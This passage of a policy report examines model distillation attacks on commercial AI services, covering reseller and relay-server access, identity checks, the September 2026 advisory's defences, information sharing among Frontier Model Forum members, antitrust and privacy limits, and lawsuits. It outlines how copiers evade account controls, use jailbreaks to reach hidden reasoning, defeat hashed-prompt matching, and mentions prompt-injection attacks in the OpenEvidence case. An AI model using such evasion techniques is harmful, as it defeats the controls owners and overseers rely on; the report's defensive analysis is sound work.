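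Resellers are the weakest point, because an identity check establishes who opened an account but not who uses it. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes businesses in Beijing that openly sell access through accounts registered abroad. Team Cymru, an internet security company, counted over 80,000 servers that relay requests from users in China to American models. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the model's owner sees only the relay server. Team Cymru could not read the traffic, so it could not confirm that any of it was extraction. Antipov relates unconfirmed reports that accounts verified by paid stand-ins are being bought and sold.

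Even perfect checks on every account would not end the trade in stored conversations, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers harder to stop than direct extraction. The original customer may have passed every check and asked only ordinary questions, and the sale happens outside the model owner's service.

### What the checks cost lawful users

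Identity checks mostly inconvenience lawful customers, because there are far more of them than unlawful ones. Anthropic does not accept digital or temporary paper identity documents, so an asylum seeker with only a temporary permit may be unable to pass the check. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* warns that the company may store a scan of a user's identity document and measurements of the face, which some countries class as biometric data. People whose governments monitor them have particular reason to hesitate before handing these over.

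Chinese citizens abroad also face uncertainty about access. Anthropic's rules depend on where a person lives and who owns a company, so a Chinese student in Toronto should qualify. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found that some users reported losing their accounts after verifying their identity with Chinese passports, while others kept access. These are self-reports, and Anthropic may have had other grounds for the closures. A researcher at a Chinese-owned laboratory in Germany faces less uncertainty but is worse off, because the ownership test excludes the laboratory whatever it studies.

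The lack of an identity check can also hurt lawful users. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 because a US order barred foreign users and the company had no immediate way to tell who they were, according to Techzine. With a working check, Anthropic could have kept serving its American customers.

### The defences in the September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three defences in their advisory of September 2026. The first is to monitor how customers use the model. The agencies suggest comparing each subscriber's payments with their usage, and looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage or for traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. Extraction tends to look like this because a copier who has paid a flat fee wants as many answers as possible. Some honest use looks the same, such as when a university group runs 10,000 test questions in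 one night or a start-up's product has just become popular.

The second defence is for an owner that suspects extraction to "subtly alter" its model's responses so that they are less useful as training data. A copier who doesn't notice will keep paying for poor material, whereas one whose account is closed will open another. But the agencies themselves report that the Chinese companies run quality tests to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers don't run these tests, so the altered answers may deceive a wrongly suspected customer for longer than they deceive a copier.

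How much harm this does depends on the alteration. If the owner only shortens the explanation and leaves the final answer intact, most customers lose little. If the alteration introduces errors, it could spoil an engineer's calculation or a published comparison of models, and nobody would know the cause. Hiding the full chain of thought from all customers, as Google and others already do, is safer because it singles nobody out and leaves the answer intact.

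Third, the agencies recommend that model owners, cloud platforms and aggregators correlate what they see. A copier that divides its requests among five services may look like a moderately heavy customer on each, and the campaign becomes visible only when someone combines the records. Competition and privacy law limit how far rival companies can combine their records.

### Customers under false suspicion

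Even a small error rate affects many people at this scale. If a company with two million paying accounts wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will treat 2,000 lawful customers as suspects. Anthropic's contract gives wrongly flagged customers little protection. Anthropic may suspend anyone it "reasonably believes" to be breaking its rules, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice. It also promises reasonable efforts to restore access once the customer has cured the problem, but customers who broke no rules cannot meet that condition.

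Anthropic offers an appeal form for banned accounts. A business customer that wants to go further has to send a formal notice, negotiate for up to 45 days and then go to private arbitration, in Dublin if it is based in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and in San Francisco otherwise. A software company in Nairobi whose product depends on Claude could lose its own customers within a week, long before an arbitrator heard the case. Even if it won, the contract would generally limit damages to what it had paid Anthropic over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits.

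Altered answers are harder to contest than a suspension because the customer does not know about them. The promise of written notice does not clearly apply either, since the service is still running. An owner could reduce the damage by first requesting identification, then lowering the usage limit, and suspending the account only after giving reasons. This would give a real copier some extra days of access, which seems a small loss compared with campaigns that have lasted weeks or months.

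### The AI Cyber Defense Act

In October 2026, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct NIST, the US standards institute, to write voluntary standards and best practices for preventing distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. The bill would also set up a roundtable of governments and companies, but it would work on using AI to defend critical infrastructure. Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a different bill with the same name in September, which does not deal with extraction. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) describes that bill as a $100 million pilot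 that would give infrastructure operators free access to AI models.

Harrigan fears that China will choose to stay six to twelve months behind the United States, copy American models for "5 to 10%" of the spending (his own estimate), and overtake when the American market falters.

The bill covers attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It defines an "entity of concern" as a foreign person or organisation headquartered in one of these countries, or one that acts under the direction of a company there, and it would let NIST's director designate others. This definition is an odd fit for a technical standard, because an engineer who studies traffic can see volume, timing and links between accounts, but often cannot see the nationality of the person behind them, which the resellers hide. Google's experience also suggests that companies in many countries attempt extraction. The power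 to designate would turn NIST, which usually works on measurement and technical guidance, into a body that names foreign companies.

The standards would be voluntary, so companies could ignore them, but such guidance can gain force if large customers require it in contracts or insurers ask about it. The House bill on model theft would have the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, publish best practices for detecting, preventing and responding to extraction. The White House also promised best practices in its April memo, as IAPS notes. IAPS argues that industry's defences are necessary but cannot by themselves solve the coordination problem or deter copying.

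### Existing standards

NIST could build on its March 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which defines model extraction as an attack in which someone queries a model to learn about its architecture and parameters. The definition depends on what the attacker is trying to learn and doesn't mention nationality or terms of use. However, it fits the present dispute imperfectly, because that dispute is about copied abilities.

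In December 2025 NIST also published a draft profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft's three focus areas are Secure, Detect and Thwart, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The National Law Review reports that NIST is preparing more detailed security controls for AI systems to go with it. Either document could include guidance on extraction, which would spare companies another set of rules.

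ETSI, a European standards body, comes closest to a practical requirement. Its 2025 technical specification TS 104 223 requires developers who offer an API to apply controls against attacks through it, and gives rate limits as an example of how to hinder reverse engineering. A limit on each account would do little against a copier with 25,000 accounts. The international standards body ISO has been working on ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats specific to AI systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories that develop the most capable models to protect the parameters against theft, which is a different problem from extraction.

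### What a common standard would have to settle

A common standard must first define an attack, because the rest of the standard depends on that definition. If breaking the owner's terms is enough, as in the House bill on model theft, each company writes its own part of the standard. A student who trained a model on Claude's answers would be an attacker, even though DeepSeek's terms would let her do the same with its answers. Companies in different countries could more easily agree on a definition based on deceptive conduct, along the lines Sokhansanj suggests, though they would still have to decide whether buying a reseller's logs counts.

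No single usage threshold separates extraction from heavy use. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day for each account, and a limit low enough to catch that would also cut off many programmers partway through a normal workday. Thresholds would have to apply to groups of linked accounts, and there could be two levels, a lower one that triggers an identity check and a higher one that justifies suspension. If the exact figures were public, copiers would stay just below them, so the published standard could include only the method and let each company show its figures to an auditor.

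Research needs an exemption that a company cannot withdraw at will. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) asks Congress for safe harbours that would protect open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing from liability. A safe harbour in US law would protect a researcher from penalties but would not oblige Anthropic to give her an account. To help researchers get access, a standard could build on Anthropic's existing special-access programmes for selected customers and let universities vouch for their staff. Copiers would try to pass as researchers, so the exemption would have to require researchers to explain their projects and keep records.

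The same think tank wants the US government to explain how its own practice fits the rules. The Defense Department's AI strategy calls for models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work. Commercial models refuse many military requests, which creates pressure to train around the refusals. A national security exemption would be hard to confine to one country, since any other government could claim it on the same grounds.

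A minimum rule on appeals might require the owner to tell a suspended customer the general reason, have a person review the case within a few days, and keep the service running at a reduced level in the meantime unless that risks serious harm. Companies will object that giving reasons helps copiers learn how they were detected. They could disclose only the broad category, such as links to other suspended accounts, and share the details only with an independent reviewer.

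An auditor could check things that customers cannot, such as how often the monitoring flags lawful accounts and whether the company applies its ownership test consistently. One template is the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which CAISI, NIST's AI centre, would certify independent organisations to audit large developers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that these audits would cover developers' compliance with the bill's transparency requirements, so Congress would have to extend the audits to include customer checks.

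Other countries would then have to recognise the result. If a cloud company in Ireland has verified a customer to an agreed standard, a developer in California could accept that check without collecting another copy of the customer's passport. Privacy regulators would need to approve the arrangement, and both sides would need to trace ownership in the same way. ISO is unlikely to adopt a text that names China as a source of attacks, because China's national standards body is a member. A neutral definition of extraction might pass, but it would apply equally to American companies, which generally distil one another's models, according to Musk's testimony.

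## Sharing information between rival companies

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to warn one another about attempts to extract their models. They share the warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, which the three companies founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the version of the story in The Star, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). Such warnings could stop a copier from using the same methods, and perhaps the same payment card, at one company after another. But rivals are nervous about cooperating because of antitrust law, and these companies have done less together than the headlines suggested.

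### Who belongs and what they exchange

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run cloud platforms that sell other developers' models, so they hold some of the customer records that those developers lack. In March 2025, a year before the Bloomberg story, all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, sets out three categories of information that members may share: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards); threats, including suspected attackers and technical signs of an attack; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons. Extraction has no category of its own but fits under threats, which include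 attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model. A company that receives a warning may use it only for safety and security, so it could use the warning to improve its monitoring but not to try to win the customers concerned.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks in the agreement's first year. They made less progress on extraction. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that antitrust law had led members to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), which quotes him, argues for a legal change that its authors helped develop, but Meserole himself speaks for the companies that do the sharing. His account suggests that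 they compare signs of extraction and then each decide alone what to do.

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and neither does any start-up. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, beginning with other leading developers. As of September 2026, its news list, *Publications*, showed no new members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

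The Frontier Model Forum has since added a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help hackers. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores: how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The scale does not cover extraction, although copiers also use jailbreaks to get at reasoning that the owner hides.

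### From one company's logs to another's

Banks and hospitals have long shared warnings about hackers through bodies called information sharing and analysis centres. When one member notices an attack, it circulates a few technical signs of it, and the others search their records for matches. CNAS recommends sharing similar signs of extraction: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts.

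A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, but it is very hard to work back from the code to an unknown text. If Anthropic finds the same prompt in 5,000 linked accounts, it can send Google the hash, and Google can check its own logs for a match without Anthropic disclosing the prompt. The method is easy to defeat, since changing a single comma produces a different code and a copier can vary the wording automatically. Hundreds of accounts that work through the same list of topics in the same order are harder to disguise, but it is also harder to describe that pattern to another company without revealing a good deal about the customers.

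Network addresses have a different drawback, because a relay server that carries a copier's requests may also carry those of students and programmers who only want to use the model. A matching address is therefore a poor reason to close an account, though it does justify a closer look.

### What sharing would cost a copier

The campaigns that Anthropic described in February comprised 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 667 per account. Suppose the copiers used each account until Anthropic closed it, and that shared warnings would have halved its useful life. Each account would then have yielded about 333 exchanges, and the same campaigns would have needed 48,000 accounts. In general, the copier's spending on accounts is

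c × N / u

where c is the cost of setting up one account, N is the number of exchanges, and u is the number of exchanges an account yields before it closes. Halving u doubles the spending.

Nobody outside the companies knows c, which includes the cost of passing any identity check, so the table uses three values for it. The last column also includes $480,000 for the answers, calculated at the list price and 2,000 tokens per exchange.

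| Assumed cost per account | 24,000 accounts | 48,000 accounts | Rise in total cost, including answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $120,000 | $240,000 | 20% |
| $50 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million | 71% |
| $200 | $4.8 million | $9.6 million | 91% |

If accounts cost $5 each, sharing warnings adds $120,000 to the cost of extraction, which would not deter a company that trains large models. At $200 each, it adds $4.8 million, which might. Warnings are therefore a stronger deterrent when identity checks have already made accounts expensive, and a weaker one when the answers are long. At 25,000 tokens per exchange, the answers alone cost $6 million, and sharing raises the total cost in the middle row by 17 per cent instead of 71.

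Halving is a reasonable guess if the copier reuses its equipment. Suppose it uses the same payment card and relay server at three companies, each of which has a 20 per cent chance of noticing them in any month. If the companies keep their discoveries to themselves, the card and server last five months on average at each one. If they share, the copier loses them everywhere as soon as one company notices. The chance of that in any month is

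1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

so they last about two months. A copier can avoid the loss by buying separate cards and servers for each company, in which case the warnings match nothing, but it then has to pay for three sets.

### The supplier that checks least

A copier can also go to a supplier that checks less. When an account costs $50 and lasts for 333 exchanges, access to a Forum member's model costs about 15 cents an exchange. Suppose a company outside the Forum makes few checks, so an account costs $5 and lasts for 2,000 exchanges. Access would then cost a quarter of a cent an exchange, one-sixtieth as much. A developer might well accept a slightly weaker teacher at that price. Lambert also points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which makes switching easier still.

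Just Security similarly argues that if several American companies have comparable newly released models, access to any one of them could be enough for a copier. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI listed Grok 4 among DeepSeek's teacher models, so copiers may already be using a company outside the Forum. A supplier with weak checks also has little reason to improve them, because it earns money from the copier's requests while some of the harm falls on its rivals.

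Sharing information can still protect an ability that only the members' models have. If the best model outside the Forum is a year behind at finding software flaws, a copier who wants that skill has to get past a member's defences. But such leads tend to be short, and a copier can also avoid those defences by buying stored conversations, a trade Martindale considers hard to stop.

Developers could release their newest models only to trusted partners at first, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model. This would delay extraction only if every company with a comparable model waited too. Agreeing to wait is legally much riskier than sharing a list of suspicious addresses, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product.

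### What US antitrust law allows

US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies could probably share a list of relay servers or hashed prompts under this rule, since it has no obvious bearing on prices. It would be legally risky for a company to share a list of its heaviest users and what each of them pays, because a rival could use it to set prices or poach customers.

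Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, by an author from the Law Reform Institute, accepts that narrow sharing of security information would probably survive a court's scrutiny, but warns that legal review causes delay. Lawyers have to examine each exchange on its facts, and cautious ones will hold up a researcher who has just spotted an attack and wants to call a counterpart at another company. Legal caution may not be the only obstacle, since rivals also have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

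The two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), addressed a similar fear in 2014, when they said in a joint statement on hacking that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement still stands, but it only partly fits extraction. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that the statement excludes information that reveals business details or affects prices, and evidence of extraction may include a lot of customer data. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, adds that the statement focuses on technical data such as IP addresses and does not adequately cover matters such as jailbreaks.

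In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, without replacing them. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, and several think tanks asked them to cover AI security. The Law Reform Institute wants a joint statement like the one from 2014. Meserole (2026) also called for clear guidance, especially on distillation, in his written testimony to Congress in June, *The AI Security Landscape*. The White House had promised in April to help companies coordinate against extraction, but by August the agencies had issued nothing on the subject.

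Private plaintiffs and states can also sue, and guidance from the agencies would not bind them. For hacking, Congress partly addressed this problem with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange certain threat information for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. Congress let the act lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and later extended it only to 30 September 2026. In June a long-term renewal was stuck, partly because of political objections to CISA, the cybersecurity agency, ArcaMax reported. Even if renewed, the act is a weak basis for sharing signs of extraction, because it deals with conventional cyber threats, and a copier who pays for an account and asks ordinary questions has not obviously hacked anything.

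Private lawsuits are a real risk. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies had publicly agreed to slow development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Although the suit does not concern threat information, it gives lawyers for the three defendants that take part in the Forum's exchange a reason to be wary of anything that looks like coordination.

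Most of the antitrust specialists questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI models, but saw value in guidance. Such agreements are much more restrictive than sharing warnings. One specialist suggested that the agencies reply promptly to companies that ask about a specific plan. According to Just Security, these replies now often take months.

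### The proposed safe harbour

In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which is modelled on the 2015 act and has a companion bill in the House. It would protect companies that exchange information and assistance about listed AI security risks, if they do so in good faith and only to address those risks. It would also protect companies that agree to delay or limit the release or use of a model, if they first notify the Justice Department in writing.

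A company that relied on the protection would have to prove its purpose in court. It would also need internal controls on what its staff could do with a rival's information. The Justice Department could still stop the cooperation by showing that it was likely to increase overall security risks.

The bill's list of risks includes distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, if it seriously threatens national security. This may not cover an ordinary Chinese company. The September advisory alleged that the campaigns probably had the Chinese government's "awareness", which is less than direction. Companies sharing information could argue that the bill covers the potential for such distillation, so they need not prove who was behind an account. They could also rely on a separate clause about unauthorised access, which expressly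 includes systematic querying to copy a model's abilities. That clause applies if the access is for the benefit of a listed state or creates a substantial risk of serious harm, such as help with a cyberweapon.

The bill would probably not cover a warning about an American start-up that had extracted a model's writing style. Google has seen extraction attempts from companies all over the world, so the bill might leave many useful warnings unprotected.

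### Joint blocking and smaller competitors

Leading companies could use shared warnings to shut out competitors. Suppose a start-up in Lyon breaks Anthropic's broad ban on competing products by selling a document-search tool. If Anthropic reports the start-up for model extraction, and OpenAI and Google close its accounts too, the start-up loses three suppliers for breaking a term that only Anthropic imposes.

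Honest mistakes would spread in the same way. Suppose three companies each wrongly flag one customer in a thousand and automatically act on one another's flags. A business that buys from all three then has about a three-in-a-thousand chance of losing access to all of them at once. Such mistakes are likely because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, every extraction method it has described also has harmless uses.

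US officials have been sceptical of the AI companies' motives, mainly over a much broader antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. One of the Chamber's experts warned more generally that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

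The Senate bill's supporters reply that it is narrow enough to prevent this. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a press release from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, quotes the competition policy chair of American Compass, a conservative think tank, who concedes that sharing between rivals can harm competition but considers the exemption well designed. The press release also states that the bill prohibits boycotts, but the bill's rule against boycotts, price-fixing and the exchange of price information applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements to limit a model's release or use. Such agreements would still have to serve only a security purpose. But the Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notice secret, so a competitor that lost access might never learn of the agreement.

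Congress could close this gap by applying the rule to both kinds of cooperation. The companies could also reduce the risk themselves by requiring a company that receives a warning to find evidence in its own records before closing an account, and requiring the sender to correct mistakes. Warnings could expire after, say, 90 days. An account might stay open a little longer under these rules, but one company's error would no longer cut a customer off from all its suppliers.

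### Sharing across the Atlantic

A US safe harbour would offer no protection in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition within the EU, wherever the companies are based, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. EU law allows some restrictive agreements if consumers share in the benefits, but companies normally have to judge for themselves whether theirs qualifies, though they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question. Sharing only technical signs of extraction should carry little risk under these rules, but keeping a common list of banned European customers would carry much more.

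Data protection law restricts the sharing of even some technical signs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that even a changing IP address can qualify. Hashing a customer's email address does not necessarily take it outside the law. Another company that holds the same address can calculate the same hash and find the person, which is also why the hash is useful to that company.

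The GDPR does not forbid this kind of sharing. It allows a company to process personal data for a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud or protecting networks, if the customer's rights do not outweigh that interest. Customers who use false identities fit the fraud example fairly well. Sharing data is harder to justify when a customer gave her real name and only broke a ban on training models on the company's outputs, since she has deceived nobody and damaged no network.

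If Anthropic wants to warn OpenAI in California about an account in Munich, it needs one legal basis for sharing the customer's data and another for sending it out of Europe. Since 2023, an EU decision has allowed transfers to US companies that join an approved privacy scheme. Transfers to other recipients generally need standard contract clauses. OpenAI would normally have to tell the customer that it had received her data, unless telling her would seriously undermine the investigation. Sharing the relay server's address and a hashed prompt might be worth this effort. Sharing her passport scan and the text of her conversations would be much harder to justify, and the receiving company seldom needs them to find a match.

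### A national centre for AI threats

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a wider channel, an AI information sharing and analysis centre led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies could exchange warnings with one another and with the government. In February 2026 a CISA official said there was no timetable for setting it up, according to FDD, which wants the government to move faster. The pending House bill on model theft would create a separate, voluntary channel for reporting extraction to the government.

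A centre's main advantage would be the range of its members. It could admit SpaceXAI, start-ups, smaller cloud companies and the aggregators that sell many models through one interface, leaving copiers with fewer unprotected suppliers. Government agencies could contribute intelligence about who runs a network of accounts, which no company can see from its own logs.

A larger membership also makes leaks to copiers more likely. The centre could reduce this risk by sharing relay-server addresses with all members but detection methods with only a smaller group. It would also have to decide whether to admit foreign developers such as Mistral. Copiers could use these developers' models as another source of answers if they were excluded, but admitting them might raise questions under US export controls. Meserole has also asked for guidance on those controls.

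Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's own, because building on established trust is faster than starting a new institution. As the Forum's director, he has an interest in that answer, but the centre's slow progress supports his argument. The Forum could widen its membership without waiting for the government, starting with its planned trial for non-members.

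## Private lawsuits: contract, trade secrets and copyright in different countries

A model's owner can also sue. As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have done so over extraction, and the difficulty of suing companies in China is only part of the reason. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* relays a report that xAI, an American company, trained a coding model on Claude's answers for months. After Anthropic cut off its access in January, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary. Anthropic could have sued xAI in the United States. It may have had commercial reasons not to, but the legal claims are also uncertain.

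The case closest to model extraction ended without a ruling. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service, accused its rival Pathway of using stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks (inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions) to build a copycat product. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) predicted that the case would test whether extraction is lawful reverse engineering or a trade secret violation. In its motion to dismiss, Pathway (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had identified no trade secret and that the federal computer-misuse law does not cover public websites. According to the law firm Steptoe, OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade secret and copyright claims and keeping its contract claim. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the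 suit in October 2025, after a defendant in another of its cases bought Pathway.

### Breach of contract

Breach of contract is the most obvious claim, because the leading American developers' terms forbid customers to build competing models. In California, the developer would have to prove that a contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the other party broke the contract, and that the breach caused the developer a loss.

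A contract claim is difficult if a reseller's staff opened the accounts under invented names, because the model's owner then has to show that the staff were acting for the laboratory. A developer that bought old logs from a reseller made no promise to the owner.

Loss is harder still to prove, because the owner was paid the price it set for the answers. It would have to show that customers left for the student model, and that they did so because of the extracted abilities, not because the student was cheap or good in other ways. A court order may therefore be worth more than damages. Proskauer (2025) describes a dispute over a legal database in which Fastcase alleges that its licensee Alexi breached the licence by training a competing research tool on the data. LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks* reports that Fastcase wants the court to order the destruction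 of the model's weights. Alexi denies any breach. Such an order would have little effect if thousands of people had already downloaded the model.

In the United States, the strongest defence is that federal copyright law overrides the contract. Some courts do not let a website use its terms to create its own version of copyright, because Congress decides which copying of texts is unlawful. In 2022 a federal appeals court relied on this reasoning to reject a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Another appeals court had rejected this defence in ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996) and enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone directory on disc. An AI company could argue that forbidding customers to build a rival product differs from forbidding them to copy text, but no court has decided the point for model outputs.

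EU law is more favourable to the owner in one respect. In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the EU's highest court held that the owner of a database with no copyright or database protection may still restrict its use by contract. But EU law also limits contracts that stop people studying software. The British firm World Programming bought a cheap learning edition of the American company SAS's statistics software, studied how it behaved and wrote a substitute. In 2012 the EU court ruled that copyright does not protect a program's functions and that a licence cannot stop a lawful user from studying them. World Programming won in England but lost in the United States on nearly the same facts, for breaking the licence and obtaining it by fraud. In 2017 a US appeals court upheld an award of $79 million against it.

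Customers who use a closed model through an API might not benefit from the EU rule, because it protects people with a right to use a copy of a program, and these customers never receive a copy.

### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must first show that the information is valuable because others do not know it, and that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must then show that the defendant wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it. Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm, considers it clear in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that a leading model's weights qualify as secret. But someone who copies a model by querying it sees only its answers, which anyone with an account can get.

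The owner could argue that the secret is everything the model has learned, and that a copier collects it piece by piece. The best precedent is Compulife v. Newman (2020), in which a competitor used a bot to copy more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held that the database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public. It also held that it might be improper to use a bot to collect more than any human could, and the competitor eventually lost the case.

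That competitor was rebuilding an existing table, entry by entry. A student model has different weights from its teacher and may even be a different size, so the copier gets similar behaviour but none of the numbers the owner kept secret. Sokhansanj thinks, for this kind of reason, that Compulife does not apply to extraction, while Beck Reed Riden can easily imagine a court extending the case.

An owner would have a stronger trade secret claim over its model's hidden chain of thought, because that is much easier to describe as secret than an ordinary answer. Sokhansanj agrees that full private reasoning would change the case but sees no evidence that copiers obtained it. The campaign that Google reported against Gemini is evidence only of an attempt to obtain such reasoning.

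Even if there is a trade secret, the copier can argue that it used reverse engineering, working out how a product functions by studying it. The US Supreme Court called this a fair and honest method in Kewanee Oil v. Bicron (1974), and the trade secrets act excludes it from "improper means". *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* (Legal Layer) argues that the privilege belongs to someone who holds a product free of restrictions, and that a customer who knowingly breaks a ban on distillation loses it. The case law is less favourable to owners, since courts have held that breaching terms of service does not turn reverse engineering into an improper means (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). The court in Bowers v. Baystate (2003), which Legal Layer cites, did enforce a ban on reverse engineering, but under contract law.

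The owner would also have to prove that the laboratory trained on the answers. Beck Reed Riden's article describes a likely defence, that the laboratory used the teacher only to check its own model's work, which produces similar traffic. Suing a business that later downloads the student is harder still, because the owner must show that the business knew or had reason to know of the wrongdoing. A company that adopted Kimi K3 after the White House publicly accused Moonshot would find it harder to claim ignorance, but the owner would first have to prove that the model contained a trade secret.

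*You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) doubts that answers available to thousands of users can count as secret or confidential in Europe. The EU's trade secrets directive allows reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product unless a contract forbids it, and lets national law limit such contracts.

### Copyright in a model's answers

A copyright claimant has to prove that it owns a protected work and that the defendant copied it. Claims over AI model outputs usually fail on the first requirement. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author, and upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register an image that the applicant said a machine had made by itself. The office considers prompts alone generally too little human input. It also rejected the argument that the law should change because foreign companies distil American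 models, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*.

Legal systems differ more on machine-written text than on reverse engineering.

| | Reverse engineering of a lawfully obtained product | Copyright in text that a machine wrote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful under trade secret law, but a contract can forbid it | None without a human author |
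| EU | Lawful unless a valid contract forbids it | None unless the text reflects a person's own creative choices |
| UK | Much as in the EU | A 1988 act treats whoever arranged for the work as its author, but courts may still require human originality |
| Japan | Generally lawful for a product on open sale | None unless a person made a creative contribution |
| China | Lawful for a product from public channels | Some courts have protected AI-made works |

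Countries that are more willing to protect AI output might give the copyright to the user rather than the model's developer. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture made with an image model and treated the user as its author, because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts. On that reasoning, a laboratory that extracted a model's answers with thousands of careful prompts would own the copyright in them. Legal Layer points out that OpenAI's terms lead to the same result, because they assign the rights in answers to the customer.

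A copier that lost the argument over ownership would still have defences. Japan's copyright act allows copying for data analysis, within limits. In Sega v. Accolade and Sony v. Connectix, American courts allowed companies to copy video-game software to study how it worked, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* argues that distillation is similar. The EU's separate database right is unlikely to help the owner, because it protects investment in collecting existing data and not in creating new data.

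### Computer misuse and unfair competition

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation, if the loss is at least $5,000 in a year. A customer accused of extracting a model can respond that the owner gave them an account. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who may use a system does not break the act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose, so breaching the terms of service is generally not enough.

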